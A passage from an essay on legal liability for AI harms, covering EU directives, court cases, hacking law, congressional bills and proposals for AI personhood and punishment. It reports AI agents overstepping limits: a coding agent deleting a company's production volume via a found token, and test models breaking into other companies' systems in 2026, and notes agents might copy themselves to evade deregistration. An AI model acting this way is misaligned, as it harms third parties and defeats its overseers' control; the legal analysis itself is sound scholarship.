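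The FTC can act on the remarks even though they were not a rule. Its main statute bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and it generally doesn't have to prove that a company intended harm. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan writes that the agency has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models. He adds that in 2024 Ferguson opposed penalising Rytr, the maker of a writing tool that customers could use for fake reviews. The two positions are consistent if responsibility lies with whoever controls the action, since Rytr's customers would have decided what to do with the text. They're harder to reconcile if a developer is responsible for every foreseeable use of its product.

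### The European directives

The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024 to replace rules from 1985. The directive treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to change their national laws. The older rules continue to cover earlier products.

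Some of the directive's provisions bear closely on the four premises. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm. Matthias drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that such products can behave unexpectedly. The directive also prevents a manufacturer from paying a victim less because a third party's act contributed to the damage. A manufacturer would therefore still owe the victim the full amount even if it persuaded a court to treat its AI system as a third party.

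The directive also makes it easier for victims to sue over systems that nobody can fully explain. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, the victim needs to show only that it is likely. In practice, a victim doesn't need to know what happened inside the network. Evidence of what happened there would be more useful to the manufacturer, which could use it to rebut the presumption.

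Unless a member state has removed this defence, manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Research on recovering a system's world model weakens the defence, because the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the manufacturer knew. A published method for finding a certain kind of mistake would count against a company even if the company had never heard of the method.

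The directive would not have helped PocketOS even if it had already applied in April, because only individuals can claim under it and it covers lost data only if the data wasn't used for professional purposes. It would cover a family's photographs wiped by a coding agent, but not car rental bookings.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with such business losses. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims that depend on somebody's fault. Under its main provision, a claimant would have had to show that a company had breached a duty meant to prevent this sort of damage, that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, and that the system's output had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach had caused the output. Evidence about the internal model would be most useful for proving this link between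 a company's carelessness and a network's output, but this is also where victims are least likely to have any. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Businesses in PocketOS's position therefore still depend on contracts and on each country's fault rules.

### Whose knowledge counts

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew, and they are hard to apply when only a program was involved at the time. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using its own software. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices, and B2C2's program sold ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that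 the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it.

No person on either side had agreed to those particular trades. The majority therefore examined what B2C2's programmer had known, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for when the program had no market data. The majority found he hadn't known that buyers would trade at that price by mistake, and held that Quoine had broken its contract. Lord Mance dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

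The majority's approach relied on the program being deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing in the same circumstances and followed rules its programmer had chosen. It would be hard to apply to Cursor because, as far as anyone knows, no engineer chose a rule that makes a coding agent look for stray tokens after a credential error, so perhaps no programmer had any relevant thoughts to examine. Developers do have some relevant knowledge, though, since Cursor's rules against destructive commands suggest that whoever wrote them had thought of the danger. Mance's test seems easier to use for systems that learn, because it requires only that a reasonable person could recognise the result as a mistake.

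A court could in principle look for the knowledge inside the network instead. If a probe showed that the model represented the volume as production, a lawyer might say that Cursor "knew". That would go well beyond what the Singapore judges did, and the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin recommend would make it unnecessary. Under those standards, courts could presume that the people behind an AI system intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, require reasonable care of them, or impose strict liability. If a chatbot invented a criminal record for a real person, a court would ask whether the company had done enough to prevent such inventions rather than whether the chatbot meant to lie.

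This seems the right approach for compensation. It also means that accepting premise 2, and even accepting that AI systems have intentions in Ward and colleagues' sense, doesn't change who pays.

### Crimes that require intent

Courts can't fully apply that solution in criminal cases. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of what they do. When a crime requires intent, prosecutors have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

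Responsibility is easy to assign when a person uses an AI system to commit a crime on purpose. Courts have long convicted people who act through an "innocent agent", such as a child sent to steal something or a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel. Responsibility is harder to assign in the case that Carro and Lagnado gave their participants, in which a man asks an AI system to make money and it hacks hundreds of bank accounts. A human employee who did this would be a criminal, but neither the man nor the developer intended the hack.

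Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law rests on the assumption that a human intended the break-in. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, has this problem. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that such laws are poorly suited to the acts of autonomous agents, though he didn't think those acts were independent of the agents' creators.

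One part of the statute applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company could be reckless if it deliberately disabled a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A prosecutor would therefore need to show that somebody meant the system to get into a computer without permission.

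Two precedents only partly cover cases in which an AI system damages someone else's computers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across a network and crashed computers, although he hadn't meant to do any damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge allowed a claim over a software update that had allegedly damaged a car's electronics. In both cases the defendant had meant to reach the computers and was wrong only about what would happen next. The cases would therefore help a prosecutor whose defendant had sent a model into someone else's system and caused more damage than expected, but they would help less if nobody had meant the model to enter that system.

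The system's own intentions could matter in one situation, if a court extended to AI systems a rule that now covers employees. American federal courts attribute to a corporation the intent of an employee who commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Under the extended rule, prosecutors would want the evidence that Ward and colleagues' test produces, such as whether the system would still have broken in if it had already had what it was looking for. Evidence that the system had a causal model and intended the intrusion would help to convict the company, and I know of no civil or criminal rule under which the same evidence would clear it.

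### The intrusions of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they were testing had gained unauthorised access to other companies' computer systems. These incidents are a clearer legal test than the PocketOS deletion because the developers were running the models for their own purposes, so there was no customer to share the responsibility, and the companies whose systems were accessed hadn't chosen to use an AI agent.

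Nobody can yet say with confidence who is liable when an AI system causes harm. The lawyers and researchers interviewed for *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees* (Newman, 2026) said that American courts had not answered the question in practice. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anybody being liable (*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc, 2026).

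Weil's warning seems right about crime, at least for a first incident. Without evidence that somebody at the developer meant a model to enter those particular systems, the intent requirement is a serious obstacle. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed prosecutors to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but an order can't change what they have to prove. After several incidents, a developer would find it harder to claim surprise. If its staff knew that a type of test was practically certain to end in an intrusion and ran it anyway, a court could find that they had acted knowingly, and perhaps intentionally.

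Negligence looks more promising. A victim would have to show that the developer owed a duty to strangers, that it was careless in containing its models, and that the victim suffered a loss that courts compensate. The last could be difficult to show if the only loss was the cost of investigating. The developer would have a weak argument that the model's actions were an intervening cause. Like the officers on the island, a developer testing a model that can break into computers has the most reason to guard against the kind of harm that occurred. In California, AB 316 would also stop the developer from arguing that the model caused the harm autonomously.

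Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their decisions about safeguards in advance, because a documented risk assessment can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. The same record can also prove that the company knew about the risk, so it helps only if the precautions were reasonable given the risks recorded.

The first lawsuit, filed on 29 September 2026, took neither route. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from other people's systems without permission, not for damages. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", though it accepted that the incident was serious. AB 316 may matter less in a case like this than it seems to, because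 it bars a defence but doesn't relieve the group of proving its case. If the computer-access law requires that OpenAI acted knowingly, the group still has to prove that.

Companies that use AI agents but don't build them have reason to follow these cases too. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, warns that a company's agent may break into someone else's system while pursuing a legitimate goal, in ways the company neither anticipated nor authorised. The same arguments about instructions and borrowed workers would then arise for that company.

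### Bills before Congress

The Trump administration has said that existing liability law works better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. Several members of Congress think existing law is too weak to do that. Josh Hawley proposed the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" at the Senate hearing.

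The proposals differ in what a victim would have to prove. A bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence standard. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Only Trahan's draft looks likely to cover an accident like the PocketOS deletion, which involved no hacking skill beyond finding a token in a file.

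Trahan's draft also seems to come closest to filling the gap that intent requirements leave. If it covers intrusions like those of summer 2026, a victim could claim compensation without having to identify anyone who intended the intrusion. Both bills were still proposals in October 2026. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules.

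## Proposals to hold the AI system itself legally responsible

Under existing law, only people and organisations can owe compensation for harm that an AI system causes, and the bills before Congress wouldn't change that. Some scholars have proposed letting victims sue the system itself, which would require making it a legal person.

Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, follows the jurist John Chipman Gray, who defined a legal person as a subject of legal rights and duties. Lawmakers can grant some of these and withhold others. For example, a company can own property, sign contracts and be sued, but it can't vote. It doesn't need to have a mind to be a legal person. Solum also mentions an Indian case in which a court appointed a lawyer for a family idol in a custody dispute over it. Lawmakers can also give a thing a duty to influence the people around it. If the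 law made a tree liable for damage from its falling branches, people would have a reason to get it trimmed.

Legal personhood in this sense doesn't depend on any of the four premises. A legislature could grant it to a device as simple as a thermostat, or treat a system with an excellent causal model as property.

### The case for personhood

Solum asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. He imagined a program that at first helps a human trustee with investments and payments. Then it becomes so good that trusts do worse when the human overrides it. Finally, someone setting up a trust leaves the human out, perhaps to save the fee or because human trustees occasionally steal.

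One objection to letting a program serve as a trustee is that a trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss, and a program owns nothing to pay with. Solum replied that the program could carry insurance, which might cost less than a human trustee's. He accepted that nobody can jail a program and that insurance might not cover deliberate wrongdoing.

Another objection is that a program may lack the judgment a trustee needs. Suppose the trust's terms require investment in bonds of the Imperial Russian government, and then a revolution makes them worthless. A sensible human would stop buying them, but a program might continue because the prices were low. With a causal model, the program could work out that the new government was unlikely to pay the old one's debts, but it would also have to understand what the trust was for.

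In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm by robots, including making the most sophisticated ones "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the less we can regard them as simple tools of their makers, owners or users, an argument close to premise 4. The resolution wasn't binding, and the Commission never proposed such a status. In 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

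Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, revive the idea without claiming anything about what AI systems are really like. They treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society can divide up and assign as it finds useful, so a system could have "sanctionability without suffrage". Their main example is a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. Maritime law faced a similar problem with ships whose owners were far away or hidden behind other companies, and it let courts arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim.

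Requiring every AI system to have a human or corporate sponsor would be simpler, but Leibo and colleagues think this isn't enough, because sponsors can die, hide, or argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the system did. The last reason seems the weakest, since a legislature could make sponsors liable even for harm they didn't foresee. Ownerless systems are a real difficulty, but the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would shut them out instead of making them persons. An agent with unclear ownership can't register, and one that loses its owner loses its authority when its credentials expire, after which other systems refuse to deal with it. The scheme works only where other systems check credentials, and the paper leaves open whether the law should ever recognise such an agent as a person.

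None of this applies to the PocketOS deletion, where the victims could identify every company involved.

### How a system could pay

Roman slave owners could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, for doing business on their behalf, and the owner's liability for that business was limited to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version, in which an AI agent would need registered capital or insurance before it could operate. The agent would also need a registration certificate, and a court could end its right to do business by revoking the certificate.

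Software can escape such penalties more easily than a ship can. An agent that has lost its registration might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes start a new one to avoid its debts. Leibo and colleagues therefore want identities that are hard to replace, with a substantial sum of money tied to each. They also want the few companies that run large language models to check an agent's credentials before serving it. Such checks would probably help, but holding the agent responsible would then depend on the cooperation of companies that the law can already reach.

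How much victims recover also depends on the size of the fund. Suppose a system's fund holds $1 million and the system causes $5 million of harm. The fund pays out everything it has. If the developer is also liable and can pay the remaining $4 million, the victims recover their whole loss. If only the system is liable, the victims bear the $4 million themselves. The table adds the case of a developer that can pay only $2 million.

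| Who is liable | Fund pays | Developer pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and developer | $1m | $4m | $0 |
| System only | $1m | $0 | $4m |
| System and a developer with only $2m | $1m | $2m | $2m |
| Only a developer with $2m, no fund | $0 | $2m | $3m |

A fund therefore helps victims when the developer might run out of money, but leaves them worse off if it replaces the developer's liability. Making the system a legal person doesn't determine whether the developer remains liable, so lawmakers would have to decide that separately. Copying the Roman cap would mean releasing the developer from liability.

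A cap also gives the developer less reason to spend on safety. Suppose the $5 million loss has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and a safeguard costing $20,000 a year would prevent it. The safeguard is worth having because it avoids an expected loss of 0.01 × $5 million = $50,000 a year. But a developer that can lose only the $1 million it put into the fund saves just 0.01 × $1 million = $10,000 a year, so it is better off without the safeguard.

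Compulsory insurance for the full $5 million would largely solve this. An insurer would charge at least $50,000 a year to cover the system without the safeguard, and much less with it. Tests of the system's causal model could help insurers set the price, for example by measuring how often a coding agent wrongly predicts that a stray token is harmless. But this does not require making the system a legal person, because the developer could take out the policy, just as drivers insure their cars.

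### Liability shields

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against electronic persons in 2017, in response to the European Parliament. They worried that people would use robots to protect themselves from liability by giving the riskiest work to a machine with almost no money to pay damages.

Their warning example is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world tin price. It borrowed heavily and became insolvent when the price collapsed. The creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but the House of Lords held that the debts belonged to the Council, which was a separate legal person. Courts can make a company's owners pay its debts, but they rarely do. If nobody directs a robot any more, courts might find no one behind it to hold liable.

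Companies already offer this kind of protection, since a developer could put each of its agents into a subsidiary with little money. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has even argued that some American company statutes allow an organisation with no human members, which software could then run. But these possibilities are a reason to require companies to hold adequate insurance, not to create another kind of legal person that might be unable to pay.

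In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields signed an open letter to the European Commission opposing electronic personhood. They wrote that the Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do. That objection is much less convincing now that AI agents can do a day's skilled work unaided. Their legal argument doesn't depend on how capable robots are. They argued that robots with the legal status of human beings would acquire human rights, and that robots with the status of companies would still need people to direct them.

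### State bans

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho was first, in 2022. Its law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but keeps it for companies that already had it. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Utah followed in 2024. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2026) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, the weather, plants or astronomical objects. Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defined governmental entities to include courts, and legal personhood to include obligations as well as rights, so a Utah judge couldn't order an AI system to pay damages.

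Those three bans were in force in 2026, and Tennessee's is probably the fourth. Its legislature passed a bill in April by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that the bill was still awaiting the governor's signature on 26 April. The survey *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts it among four bills that have passed, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in late June. The bill excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". A company isn't a natural person either, so that exclusion alone might not rule out giving AI a legal status like a company's.

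Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March by 94 votes to 2. Representative Cody Maynard, who supports it, said that AI shouldn't have "any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found that the sponsors of such bills were mainly concerned with religion, child safety and keeping humans accountable for harm. It argues that the bans add little to accountability because the law can already hold several parties responsible at once.

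A ban on legal personhood for AI systems would stop a company from arguing, as Air Canada did, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but Air Canada lost even without such a ban. California's AB 316 deals with the problem more directly by barring the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 also leaves lawmakers free to reconsider personhood later, though a legislature can always repeal a ban.

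### Making inner capacities count

Philosophers usually require more for personhood than lawyers do. Ward (2025) argues in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that an AI system must have agency, theory of mind and self-awareness to be a person, but allows that these may not be sufficient.

A causal model contributes most to agency. In Ward's account, a system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly across a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. Ward cites Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem to suggest that a system that adapts this well has a rich causal model, and adds that having such a model makes it more plausible to credit the system with beliefs and intentions.

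Ward also expects an AI person to communicate using theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, such as beliefs about what somebody else believes. Ward doesn't mention causal models here, and an agent can have an excellent causal model without having theory of mind. A coding agent might predict exactly what a command will do to a server but not what the engineers think it will do. If its causal model included people's beliefs as variables, the agent could use them to predict behaviour. In the PocketOS case, such an agent might have worked out that the engineers thought the token could only manage web domains, and that they would have stored it more carefully if they had known it could do more.

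Self-awareness has four parts in Ward's account:

- knowing facts about oneself
- knowing that those facts apply to oneself, and acting accordingly
- learning about one's own states by introspection
- reflecting on one's goals and being able to change them

A causal model might contain facts about the system itself, and the system would plan better if it could tell which actions were its own. Introspection requires access to the system's internal states, which a model of the outside world doesn't provide. A causal model helps least with reflection, because a system could predict what would happen if its goals changed without evaluating whether its present goals are good. Ward knew of no tests of reflection in AI systems, and found the evidence on whether any current system is a person "surprisingly inconclusive".

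Ward asks what AI systems are and how we should treat them, not who should pay for accidents. The three conditions would be a poor test for legal liability, since a company could wait for its money while experts argued about whether the defendant could reflect on its goals. Ward also raises a problem that any scheme for suing AI systems would have to solve. If thousands of copies of a model are running, it isn't clear whether the person is the model, each copy, or a copy with a little extra training, and a victim would need to know which of them owned the fund.

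### Punishing an AI system

In 2015 Swiss police seized a program called Random Darknet Shopper. The program was part of an art project and could spend $100 in bitcoin each week on an online market, where it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned the program and everything it had bought except the Ecstasy. Abbott and Sarch (2019) use the case in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* to ask whether the law should ever convict a program of a crime.

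Abbott and Sarch concentrate on what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine does something that would be a crime for a person and no identifiable human has acted with criminal culpability. The AI that hacked bank accounts after a harmless request for money could be an example. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy thinks an AI system that meets every element of an offence should be criminally liable for it, as a company would be. The obvious objection is that a machine has no guilty mind, and Abbott and Sarch consider three ways to overcome it.

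A court could attribute a human's intent to the AI system, as courts do when they convict a company based on an employee's intent. This helps little in the hard cases, where no human had the intent. Alternatively, legislators could create strict liability offences, which require no intent, for AI systems. Critics say that such offences punish the innocent, but Abbott and Sarch think this matters less for systems that have no feelings or interests. However, they worry that convictions without fault would weaken the criminal law's power to condemn.

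The third way is to define intent and knowledge for machines. On this approach, a self-driving car intends to hit a pedestrian if it watches for ways to make a collision more likely and adjusts its driving accordingly. A system knows something if it reliably acts as though that thing were practically certain, and changes its plans when it learns otherwise. It would be legally culpable if it could take account of people's legally protected interests but acted in a way that gave them too little weight. Abbott and Sarch don't claim that the system would also deserve moral blame.

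Evidence of a causal model would be most useful for this third approach, because a system can steer towards an outcome only if it can tell which actions make that outcome more likely. But a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the model exists. Abbott and Sarch say that a court could infer intent from behaviour, as juries do with people, with help from experts who explain in general terms how such systems work. For the PocketOS deletion, experts could test whether Cursor would have tried another way if the first delete command had failed, which bears on whether it intended to delete the volume. They could also test whether it would have stopped on learning that the volume was live, which bears on whether it knew what was there.

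Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI systems is coherent in theory but not justified. Punishment could deter developers, owners and users, and express society's condemnation of the harm. But it would require radical changes to the law, could hurt innocent people who own or rely on the system, and might encourage the view that AI systems have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

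Their conclusion is persuasive, partly because most of the deterrence they describe works through humans. If a court fined a program that owns nothing, the program's owner would have to pay, and the court could simply fine the owner directly. Switching off the model that Cursor uses would punish thousands of customers who had nothing to do with the deletion.
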